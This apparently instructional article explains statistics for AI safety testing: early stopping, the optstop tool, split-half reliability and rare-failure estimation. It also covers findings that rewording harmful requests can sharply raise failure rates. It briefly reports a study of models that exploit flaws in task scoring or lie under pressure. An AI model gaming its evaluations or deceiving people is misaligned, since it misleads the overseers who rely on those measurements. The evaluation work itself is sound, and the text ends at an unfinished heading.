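Suppose evaluators plan 1,000 trials but stop after 100 if none has failed, and report a failure rate of 0%. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of such evaluations stop early. The rest run all 1,000 trials and report the share that failed. The average reported rate is 0.67%, a third too low, because evaluators report an unusually good start as the final result but dilute an unusually bad one with later trials.

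Stopping at the first failure overstates the failure rate on average. If the true rate is 1%, a red-teamer who stops at the first unsafe response, on trial n, and reports a rate of 1/n will report 4.7% on average. For example, a first failure on the tenth trial gives an estimate of 10%.

Repeated checking also makes confidence intervals less reliable. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if evaluators calculate it once, at a sample size they chose in advance. If they calculate it at five equally spaced points during the run, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14%, and at ten points it is about 19%, even when failures are plentiful. Evaluators who may stop at any of those points, and who prefer some answers to others, can end up with an error rate close to these figures.

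### Stopping rules with known error rates

One remedy is to keep sampling until a set number of failures, k, has occurred. Statisticians call this *inverse sampling*. If the run ends after N trials, an unbiased estimate of the failure rate is:

(k − 1) / (N − 1)

The last trial is always a failure, so the formula excludes it from the counts of both failures and trials. If the run stops at the tenth failure, on trial 1,000, the estimate is 9/999, or 0.90%, and an exact 95% interval runs from about 0.48% to 1.7%.

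If a run stops at its kth failure and failures are rare, the standard error is about 1/√(k − 2) times the rate. A run that continues to 100 failures therefore measures any small rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value, and planners don't have to guess the rate beforehand.

Stopping after k failures can require a long run, because it takes k/p trials on average, where p is the failure rate. Collecting 100 failures at a rate of 0.1% takes an average of 100,000 trials. The run never ends if the model never fails, so evaluators need to cap the number of trials. If they reach the cap with fewer than k failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval for that number of trials is still valid. The failures must also be independent, so each trial should use a newly drawn prompt.

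A sequential test suits a decision between two possible failure rates. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method for quality control in the 1940s. After every trial, evaluators update the likelihood ratio between the two rates, and they stop when the ratio is large or small enough to choose one.

To choose between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% with about a 5% chance of error either way, evaluators track the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 1% divided by their probability if it is 0.5%. They stop when this ratio reaches 19 or 1/19. Each failure doubles the ratio, and each safe response reduces it by about half a percent. Evaluators accept the lower rate after 585 trials if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 139 trials to that number. They accept the higher rate if, for example, five failures occur in the first 108 trials.

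By Wald's approximations, this test takes about 1,360 trials on average if the true rate is 1% and 1,710 if it is 0.5%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates takes about 3,130. The saving applies only to the decision, because the share of failures when the test stops is still a biased estimate of the rate.

Evaluators who want an interval they can check at any time can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every look. One simple version keeps each candidate rate for which the binomial probability of the observed number of failures is above:

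1 / [20(n + 1)]

A 95% interval stays valid however long the run continues if it includes every failure rate whose posterior density, starting from a uniform prior, is at least 1/20. The chance that the true rate's density ever falls below this threshold is at most one in twenty. The resulting interval is wider than one designed for a fixed number of trials. With ten failures in 1,000 trials, it runs from 0.21% to 2.8%, compared with 0.48% to 1.83% for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

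A less demanding compromise is to fix a small number of looks at the results in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With five looks, a permitted error of 5% becomes 1% per look. The table compares the limits after 520 trials with no failures.

| When the evaluators may stop | 95% upper limit after 520 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Only after trial 520 | 0.57% |
| At any of five planned looks | 0.88% |
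| At any time | 1.76% |

### AISI's optstop

AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, an open-source tool that determines when to stop an evaluation while it is running. It can end the repeated runs of a single prompt or a model's whole test on a task. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), describes two stopping rules.

The precision rule stops the test when a credible interval (97% by default) becomes narrower than a chosen width. If that would take too long, the stabilisation rule can stop the test instead. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops the test when the slope is close to zero, after checking that the widths have not begun to fall faster. If neither rule's condition is met, the test runs to its full planned length.

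Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. The tasks were capability benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. In each setting, Pilditch completed all of the roughly 2,000 planned runs, ten for each of about 200 items, and then worked out where the tool would have stopped with a target width of five percentage points. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and between 59% and 84% on the pass-or-fail tests, which are closest to most safety evaluations. The estimates at those points differed from the full-run estimates by 0.6 points on average.

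Much of the saving comes from the size of the original plan, which was 2,000 runs. The tool stopped after 318 runs in the setting with the lowest performance, where GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of hard mathematics problems. The fixed sample-size formula gives about 360 independent trials for the same precision, so a planner with a good guess at the rate would not have scheduled 2,000. The tool has the advantage of not needing that guess. An average difference of 0.6 percentage points is trivial for a benchmark score, but it would be more than half of a 1% failure rate.

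The stabilisation rule shares a weakness with any rule that looks for a curve to flatten. An interval that narrows as 1/√n never stops changing, but its slope eventually falls below any threshold. The rule can therefore stop a run while the interval is still narrowing, although AISI explains the rule by saying that once the interval has stopped changing, the data have "nothing more to tell us". Pilditch separately tested the rule on artificial data, with its settings relaxed so that it would take effect. The precision that evaluators specified made almost no difference, as the rule saved 75% to 81% of trials whether the target width was five points or half a point.

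Pilditch also replayed each dataset in 15 random orders. In the pass-or-fail and continuous settings, the interval at the stopping point contained the tool's own full-run estimate all 90 times. A separate simulation, without early stopping, compared the intervals with known true rates between 10% and 90%. Intervals labelled 94% contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples, differences between items and the indirect way the model estimates a population average.

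Nearly all of the gap arises because optstop's interval describes average performance on the tested items, while the simulation checked it against the average for the population they were drawn from. With the simulation's settings, an estimate of the population average has twice the variance of an estimate for the tested items alone, so a correct 94% interval for those items would contain the population average about 82% of the time. Evaluators who want to make a claim about new prompts need a wider interval than optstop reports.

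Pilditch defends checking the results repeatedly during a run by citing the *Stopping Rule Principle*, under which a Bayesian result depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the run stopped. This is correct for someone who accepts the prior. But a sceptical outsider would want to know whether the intervals will contain the true rate 97% of the time, whatever that rate is, and the principle doesn't guarantee this. Pilditch also concedes that the principle doesn't strictly apply to single items, where the tool adjusts its prior to the data.

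### Optstop and rare events

The tool includes a safeguard for rare events. When estimated performance is below 1%, it multiplies the interval width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter. A five-point target thus becomes a one-point target. None of the nine main settings had performance that low, so the reported savings do not cover this case.

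Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data with 200 items and ten runs each. With a nominal success rate of 1%, the generated data had an actual rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With the safeguard at a factor of five, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 trials and added little accuracy.

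In that test, however, the safeguard took effect when the estimate was below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. At trial 120 the estimate was 2.7%. If the software compares that estimate with the threshold, the safeguard would not have been active at the default setting, and the run would have stopped as early as it did without one. Evaluators who expect rare failures should set the threshold well above the rate they hope to measure.

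Evaluators should also score each failure as 1 and each safe response as 0. The safeguard protects only against missing rare successes, because Pilditch designed it for capability tests. If a refusal counts as a success, a model with a 1% failure rate scores 99%, and the tool may stop the run early without applying the safeguard.

Even with the right settings, the tool cannot estimate an overall failure rate of 0.1%, because its statistical model doesn't allow any item's rate to fall below 0.25%. A target interval width of one percentage point is also coarse for rare failures. With a uniform prior and independent trials, 348 responses without a failure would give a 97% interval narrower than one point, and a model that fails once in a thousand responses has a 71% chance of producing them.

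AISI suggests that new users first run the tool in "shadow mode", where the evaluation runs to the end and the tool only records where it would have stopped. This is sensible for benchmark scores, but the full run is a weak standard of comparison for rare failures. At a 1% failure rate, 2,000 independent trials contain only about 20 failures and give a 95% margin of error of ±0.44 percentage points.

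## What does a split-half check show?

A split-half check divides the results of a finished evaluation into two halves and compares them. It is easy to run because it needs no new trials, and agreement between the halves looks reassuring. Evaluators use the term for two different calculations. Some compare the overall failure rates of the two halves. Others calculate many scores in each half, such as a failure rate for every prompt, and correlate the two sets.

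### One failure rate in two halves

Suppose 1,000 independent trials each have a 1% chance of failing, and the evaluators split them into two halves of 500. The failure rate in each half has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500), or 0.44 percentage points. The variances of the two halves add, so the gap between their rates has a standard error of √2 × 0.44, or 0.63 points. In 95% of such evaluations, the gap is smaller than about 1.2 points (1.96 × 0.63). One half could have two failures and the other eight, giving rates of 0.4% and 1.6%, by chance alone.

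The check is therefore too coarse to detect even a large change. If a model update halfway through doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the expected gap between the first 500 trials and the last 500 would be one point, which chance alone could produce.

Close agreement between the halves is weak evidence too that the failure rate is reliable. After the run, the number of failures is fixed, and a random split assigns each one to a half much as a coin toss would. Ten failures split five and five about a quarter of the time, and they split eight and two, or more unevenly, about 11% of the time. These odds are the same whether the ten failures came from ten unrelated prompts or all from one family, so a random split of the trials can't reveal clustering, though a comparison of fresh batches can.

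If a run has no failures, neither half can have any, so splitting it adds no evidence about the failure rate. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the failure rate p is below 0.30% with 95% confidence. Each half of 500 trials, taken alone, only puts it below 0.60%. Combining the halves doesn't justify a limit lower than 0.30%, because the probability that both have no failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, or (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is the probability already used to calculate that limit.

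### Correlating many scores

The other check applies when evaluators want to know which prompts, families or models fail more than others. Suppose they run each prompt several times, split its runs into two halves of h runs each, and calculate its failure rate in each half. The correlation r between the two lists of rates measures how consistently the halves separate risky prompts from safe ones.

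Let B again be the between-prompt variance and W the within-prompt variance. A rate based on h runs has variance B + W/h. The two rates for a prompt share its failure probability but have independent random errors, so their covariance is B. The expected correlation is therefore approximately:

r = B / (B + W/h)

This is the *reliability* of a score based on h runs, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between prompts. But evaluators will report the rate from all 2h runs, which has a reliability of B / (B + W/2h). Rearranging the formula for r gives W/h = B(1 − r)/r, and substituting this gives the *Spearman-Brown correction*:

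full-length reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

In the running example, each prompt's ten runs split into two halves of five. The correlation between the halves, r, is 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.008/5), or 0.54, and the correction raises it to 0.70. If the evaluators ran every prompt another ten times, the new rates should correlate with the old ones at about 0.70.

With a single run in each half, r is B/(B + W), which is the intraclass correlation ρ. The reliability of R runs is:

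Rρ / [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the design effect. Solving for R gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability T:

R = [T / (1 − T)] × [(1 − ρ) / ρ]

The table applies this formula to the running example, the rough estimate for Qwen on AIRBench, and the median model in Zhou and colleagues' coding study.

| Target reliability | Running example (ρ = 0.19) | Qwen on AIRBench (ρ ≈ 0.63) | Coding problems (ρ = 0.74) |
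|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 0.80 | 17 runs | 3 runs | 2 runs |
| 0.90 | 38 runs | 6 runs | 4 runs |
| 0.95 | 80 runs | 12 runs | 7 runs |

Split-half reliability can be high even when the overall failure rate is imprecise. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula, so the expected reliability is the same for 100 prompts as for 10,000, although the overall rate is ten times as precise with the larger set. For the median model in the coding study, five runs per problem have a reliability of about 0.94, but the repeats add little information about how the model would perform on new problems.

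Nor does high reliability guarantee a precise rate for each prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives a formula for turning the coefficient into an error bar:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

With 38 runs per prompt, the running example has a reliability of 0.90 and a standard error of measurement of 1.5 percentage points. The standard error is averaged over all prompts, including the 95% that never fail and so have no random error. For a fragile prompt that fails 20% of the time, the standard error is 6.5 points.

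The result of a single split depends on which runs land in which half, so researchers often repeat the split hundreds of times and average the results. *Cronbach's alpha*, a common reliability coefficient, gives the average over all possible equal splits in one calculation. Averaging removes the luck of the split but adds no data, because every split uses the same prompts and responses.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used random splits to check whether irrelevant text in a prompt had a reproducible effect on a model's accuracy on each question. It ran 20 trials per question with the extra text and 20 without. The correlation between halves averaged 0.73 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 0.50 on the harder test HLE, which the Spearman-Brown correction raises to about 0.84 and 0.67. The extra text affected different models on different questions, and the split-half correlations showed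 that random noise could not explain these differences. The check suits this study well because its claim was about individual questions.

### What evaluators split decides what they test

A split can only test something that differs between the halves.

| What the evaluators divide | What both halves still share | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated runs of each prompt | Prompts, families and grader | Randomness in the responses |
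| The prompts within each family | Families and grader | The choice of prompts, plus randomness in the responses |
| Whole families | Grader | The choice of families, plus both of the above |

How evaluators split the data also limits which scores they can correlate. Dividing the runs gives two rates for every prompt, and dividing the prompts gives two for every family. Dividing whole families gives two rates for each model, so evaluators need several models to calculate a correlation. With one model, they can only compare the two rates.

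Suppose a test has 20 families of 50 prompts, with one response to each prompt. One family fails on ten of its 50 responses and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 1%. The evaluators shuffle the prompts and split them in half, and each half happens to get five of the failures, so both halves also have a failure rate of 1%.

Now suppose that users also send a twenty-first kind of request, which the evaluation omits, and that the model fails on 20% of those too. If all 21 kinds are equally common, the real failure rate is 1.9%. The two halves still give identical estimates, but those estimates are only about half the real rate because neither half includes the twenty-first kind. More random splits would not reveal the error, and neither would more runs of the same prompts.

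Splitting by family at least warns that the result depends heavily on which families are in the test. One half of the families would have a combined failure rate of 2% and the other half a rate of 0%. If failures were independent, ten failures would all land in the same half only about once in 500 splits. The gap doesn't identify the missing family, and it wouldn't appear if the test contained no failing family.

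The two halves of a random split can also agree closely when a test mixes several kinds of behaviour. HarmBench, for example, combines direct harmful requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to part of the HarmBench results of 81 AI systems on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and used these models to predict the rest. A model that gave each system a separate refusal ability for each of the three kinds of request had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best model with a single ability.

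Random halves of HarmBench would contain roughly the same mix of the three kinds, so they could rank the 81 models almost identically without measuring any single tendency to refuse. Splitting HarmBench by kind of request would be a harder test. Two sets of safety tests can disagree badly when their contents differ. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models on newly generated red-team prompts and on an aggregate of existing safety tests, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.016. The aggregate combined tests of refusal, which correlated positively with the new prompts, and tests of content moderation, which correlated negatively.

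### Why the coefficient can mislead

Reliability depends on how large the real differences between the scored units are relative to random error, so it falls when the units become more alike, even if they are measured no less precisely. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 independent trials on each of many models. If the models' true failure rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured rates have a typical error of 0.94 points and a reliability of 0.97. If the true rates average 1% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the typical error falls to 0.31 points, but reliability also falls, to 0.48.

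*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found this effect in real data. It used an angle to describe how each of 40 automated judges scored, and calculated the angle separately on random halves of the test items. On three scoring tasks, the angles differed between halves by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees on average, and the judges' rankings in the two halves correlated at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.74. On another task, the difference was slightly smaller, at 2.2 degrees, but the correlation was about zero because the judges' angles were so close together that there was almost no order to reproduce.

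As models improve and their scores on a safety test move closer together, the two halves of the test may rank them quite differently, even though both halves correctly show that all the models usually refuse. In Stewart and colleagues' data, the average pass rate on three other refusal tests was between 92% and 94%, with nearly every model passing nearly every prompt.

When failures are rare, most prompts also score zero in both halves. With 1,000 prompts from the running example and ten runs each, only about 45 prompts would show any failure, and the correlation would depend almost entirely on them. About half of the 45 would fail in both halves and the rest in only one. Yet the halves would agree on whether a prompt had failed about 98% of the time, nearly all of it from prompts with no failures in either half. The number of prompts that fail in both halves and the number that fail in only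 one are more informative than the agreement percentage or the correlation.

With only two runs per prompt, the split-half correlation is close to arbitrary, because it depends on how many prompts fail both times, and only about two do. The correlation would be about −0.01 if no prompts failed both times, 0.19 if two did, and 0.39 if four did. If no run fails, the correlation is undefined, because the scores don't vary and the formula divides zero by zero.

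Errors shared by both halves do not lower the split-half coefficient. A grader that always misses the same kind of unsafe response will miss it in both halves. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore warns that a biased judge "can be perfectly reliable yet invalid".

### A study of 25 models

A limited search found no safety evaluation that gives a split-half figure for its failure rates. The closest was *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which measured how often models gave in to pushback, exploited flaws in a task's scoring or lied under pressure, and tested whether the models could predict their own behaviour. It reports that the predictions were split-half reliable, but for the measured behaviour it used simulation to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the random error in the measured rates.

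In general, that ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so even the true rates would correlate at only 0.84 with scores that have a reliability of 0.70. Blandfort and Pawar left out combinations of model and test where behaviour was too noisy or too close to constant to rank. This makes sense for a study of prediction, but in a safety evaluation it could remove models that rarely fail.

The highest published figures come from a questionnaire. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models from 17 developers to rate from 1 to 5 how well statements described their usual behaviour. Each model answered each item 30 times in separate conversations. Contreras kept 100 of 240 direct statements, which formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

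Contreras calculated split-half reliability by dividing each scale into odd- and even-numbered items, correlating the 25 models' scores on the two halves, and applying the Spearman-Brown correction. The results ranged from 0.927 to 0.995. This split checks how much scores depend on the choice of items. A separate comparison of runs 1–15 with runs 16–30 checks how much they depend on sampling noise, and it gave correlations of at least 0.965.

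These figures are strong evidence that the questionnaire ranks these 25 models consistently. They have little bearing on rare failures, because each score is an average of hundreds of five-point ratings and the models' scores differed widely. Contreras also selected the items because they varied together across the same models, which produces some of the agreement between odd and even items. Recalculating the reliability from runs 16–30 barely changed it, but that check reused the same models and items.

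Splitting the items by format gave a very different result. Contreras had also written multiple-choice scenarios for the same intended traits. The models' rankings on the scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on the direct statements, with an average correlation of −0.07.

The questionnaire scores were also a poor guide to behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The ratings were much less consistent than the questionnaire, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62 averaged over 1,000 random splits. They were still consistent enough to reveal a strong relationship if there was one, but the average correlation between the questionnaire and the human ratings was 0.09. Guardedness is the scale closest to safety because it covers refusal and caution. Its questionnaire scores had a split-half reliability of 0.977 but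 a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings.

### Several sources of error at once

Each split gives one number, which combines every source of error that differs between the halves. *Generalisability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a way to estimate these sources separately. In a *G-study*, researchers vary several conditions together, such as prompts and graders, and estimate how much variance each contributes. They then use those estimates in a *D-study* to predict the reliability of designs they haven't run.

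When every model answers the same nᵢ prompts and the same nᵣ graders score every response, the generalisability coefficient is:

G = V / (V + I/nᵢ + J/nᵣ + E/(nᵢnᵣ))

V is the variance of the models' true average scores. I measures how much the models' relative standing changes from prompt to prompt, and J measures how much it changes from grader to grader. E is the remaining variance. With only one source of error, the formula reduces to the reliability formula above. Zhou and colleagues describe their split of variance between problems and runs as the simplest case of this theory.

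The formula shows when adding prompts stops helping. Suppose V is 4, I is 300, J is 1 and E is 500, all in squared percentage points.

| Prompts | Graders | Verdicts per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.83 |

Adding prompts never reduces J/nᵣ, the error from a grader that favours some models over others. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this argument about benchmarks scored by language models and calls running more items "futile" for reducing this error.

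G concerns only the differences between models. If a grader lowers every model's failure rate by the same amount, the ranking and G stay the same, but a model could appear to meet a fixed safety limit that it actually exceeds. Deciding whether a model meets such a limit therefore requires an estimate of the error in the score itself. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* projects that error for a planned number of items, prompt wordings and repeated runs. It recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in deployment, but cautions that the results depend on which prompts and judges the pilot includes.

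*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied the theory to safety tests. The study ran six leading models on four benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and telling users what they want to hear. Each model worked either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, programs that break up a task or make the model work through it in steps. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%.

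For a single safety score combining the four benchmarks, G was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in that score reflected consistent differences between models. Gringras concludes that such a score should not be used to decide whether to release a model. But the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, despite 60,112 scored responses. Those responses came from only six models, and more responses from the same six cannot show how much models in general differ.

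## How can failures too rare to count be estimated?

A model that fails once in 100,000 responses will fail about ten times a day if users send it a million prompts a day, yet a test of ordinary size will almost certainly miss the problem. Estimating the rate to within half its value takes about 1.5 million independent trials, which would contain only about 15 failures. An upper bound takes fewer trials, since 300,000 without a failure put the rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, but it doesn't estimate the rate itself. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a behaviour occurs under realistic prompts, also loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

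Researchers have developed three ways to estimate rare failures with fewer trials. They can sample responses from a less safe model and correct for the difference, concentrate on the inputs where failures are most common, or extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Each method adds an assumption, and the results can look normal even if it is false.

### Sampling from a less safe model

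Let y be a complete response to a fixed prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model under test gives it. Let f(y) be 1 if the grader marks the response as a failure and 0 if not. The prompt's failure probability μ is the total probability of its unsafe responses:

μ = Σ p(y) f(y)

Now take a second model, the substitute, which gives the same response with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) doesn't change the sum:

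μ = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × f(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the substitute, so evaluators can estimate it by drawing k responses from the substitute, adding up the *weights* p(y)/q(y) of those that fail, and dividing by k. This method is called *importance sampling*. The estimate has the right expected value as long as the substitute can produce every unsafe response that the original can.

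In the following toy example, the original model has only three possible responses to a prompt, and 0.01% of its responses are unsafe.

| Response | Original model | Balanced substitute | Weight | Lopsided substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| Unsafe answer A | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 | 49.9% | 0.00004 |
| Unsafe answer B | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.08 |

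In 500 responses from the balanced substitute, about 250 are unsafe, and each unsafe response has a weight of 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%, and its standard error is 4.5% of that estimate. Plain sampling would need five million responses for the same precision.

The lopsided substitute is just as unsafe, but it rarely gives answer B, which accounts for 80% of the original model's failures. In 61% of samples of 500, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. The 95% interval calculated from such a sample runs from about 0.0018% to 0.0022%, so an evaluator could not detect the error from it. If B appears once, the estimate is about 0.018%. The estimates average 0.01% over many repetitions, but an evaluator usually has only one sample.

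If the substitute never gave answer B, the estimate would settle at 0.002% however many responses the evaluators drew. A standard check is whether the weights average 1 across all responses, including safe ones. It would not reveal this error, because the average without B would still be 0.99992.

### Why long responses are harder

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) identify this as a central difficulty of applying importance sampling to language models.

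Suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 10% on each token, in either direction and independently across tokens. The logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √T after T tokens. The effective sample size of a set of weighted responses is the square of the sum of their weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, 10,000 responses of 100 tokens are equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted ones, and 10,000 responses of 400 tokens to about 180. At 1,000 tokens, a handful of responses would hold most of the total weight.

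The weights vary less when the substitute is more like the original, but failures also become rarer, so evaluators have to find a compromise. A substitute with a high failure rate can still be a poor choice, like the lopsided one above, which fails half the time.

### A test on 313 harmful requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the method on five safety-trained open models. They used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, one of the suites in Kaur's audit, without any jailbreak. A grading model scored each response, and responses that scored at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful.

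The study first used plain sampling, with 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely response was harmful on 1.6% of requests, but 74.0% of requests drew at least one harmful response in 10,000. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of this increase could come from grading errors, because one response wrongly flagged as harmful is enough for a request to be counted.

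Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 responses per request from a less safe version of each model, reweighted them and compared the results with the 10,000-response estimates. The error, measured as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, fell much faster than with plain sampling. They report matching plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, where a plain sample of that size would usually contain no failures.

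The comparison is weakest for rare failures, where the method would be most useful. If the true probability of failure is one in 10,000, the reference sample of 10,000 responses contains one failure on average. A single failure gives a 95% interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in the reference sample, which would exclude 37% of requests with that true probability. The remaining reference estimates would be about 58% too high on average, so even a perfect importance-sampling estimate would look too low.

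They also had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. Rewording could change the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, and for one request to Phi-4 it rose from about one in a million to 19%. A check with fresh plain samples supported the finding, which was needed because the highest of 25 estimates may be high partly by chance. Of 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 11% drew a harmful response within 100 attempts in their original wording, and 61% did in their riskiest rewording. A very precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model would respond to other users asking for the same thing.

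Some published estimates are far too small to check this way. One request to Phi-4 has an estimated failure probability of 5 in a trillion. That could be correct, or the substitute could have missed the most likely way for the model to fail.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason at length before answering. Agents produce much longer outputs, where unstable importance weights are a greater risk.

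### Checks against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues examined much rarer events, using two small models and more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. Many were simple, such as whether particular tokens appeared in the output. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the substitute.

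That saving comes with a wide margin of error. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates from 128 responses to GPT-2 were typically within a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that an update halved the rate.

Other methods don't use a substitute. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, pausing during generation to move more of the sampling budget to partial responses that seem likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. When methods of this kind copy a partial response, they divide its weight among the copies, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. But if the internal signal misses a route to failure,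 that route gets few copies and the estimate will usually be too low.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses no substitute. Its method repeatedly changes responses, using a score to guide the search. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their own test events, it found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result shows that a search can find nothing even when the event is known to be possible.

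### Learning which inputs fail

The same reweighting works for inputs. Suppose again that a fixed list has 20 equally weighted prompt families, and only one ever produces failures, on 20% of responses. With 1,000 randomly chosen trials, the overall rate has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. If evaluators give half the trials to the failing family, each of its failures gets a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. The standard error falls to 0.09 points, which would take about 11,000 trials with random sampling. Clustering makes ordinary sampling less precise, but it helps evaluators who know which families fail.

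Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to find rare failures. They took nine templates from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math 7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 fractions that could appear in that position.

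Their program learns the sampling distribution as follows.

1. Choose every possible name and number equally often, and run the model on a sample of the resulting problems.
2. Make the values that appear in failed problems more likely, using weights to correct for values that the program already favours.
3. Repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix the learned distribution with the uniform one, so that between 10% and 50% of draws are still uniform.
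5. Estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each failure.

The uniform share keeps every input possible. If it is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much one surprising failure can distort the estimate. But the program may then sample failures it hasn't learned about only a tenth as often as plain sampling would.

For intervals of the same width, the savings ranged from nothing to a factor of 156, and most exceeded a factor of two. The factor of 156 is an outlier from Gemini on one template, with failure defined as a wrong majority vote among 16 answers. On the same template, the saving was a factor of 2.75 with eight answers and almost nothing with four. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the inputs that fail consistently, which are the easiest to learn.

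This definition suits mathematics better than safety because majority votes, like Larsen's majority labels, hide prompts that fail only occasionally. Taking a majority vote over 16 responses per prompt would make the running example's overall failure rate appear to be 0.035% instead of 1%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting.

They checked their 99% intervals by drawing 100 sets of samples for each design, and counted a saving only if at least 98 of the intervals contained the reference rate. This check is useful, but a method whose intervals contain the reference rate only 95% of the time would still pass it 12% of the time. The reported savings also come from the designs that turned out best, so evaluators who must choose a design in advance may save less.

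The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, or ten failures per million, compared with 1,000 per million at 99.9%. The lowest failure rate Kim and colleagues measured was 0.017% (99.983% reliability), for gpt-oss-20b on one template. They did distinguish models between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. On the same template, with votes among 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen on 0.061%.

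Where they saw no failures, they give a 99% upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, which would meet the 99.999% standard. That limit corresponds to a million independent trials without a failure, but they drew from stored answers to roughly 100,000 problems, and drawing the same answers again adds no evidence about the model. If each problem counts once, the limit is about 0.0053%, which doesn't meet the standard.

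Learning a distribution also requires some failures as examples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers them and returns an estimate of zero. In that case, evaluators should instead use the upper limit on the failure rate from the trials they ran.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

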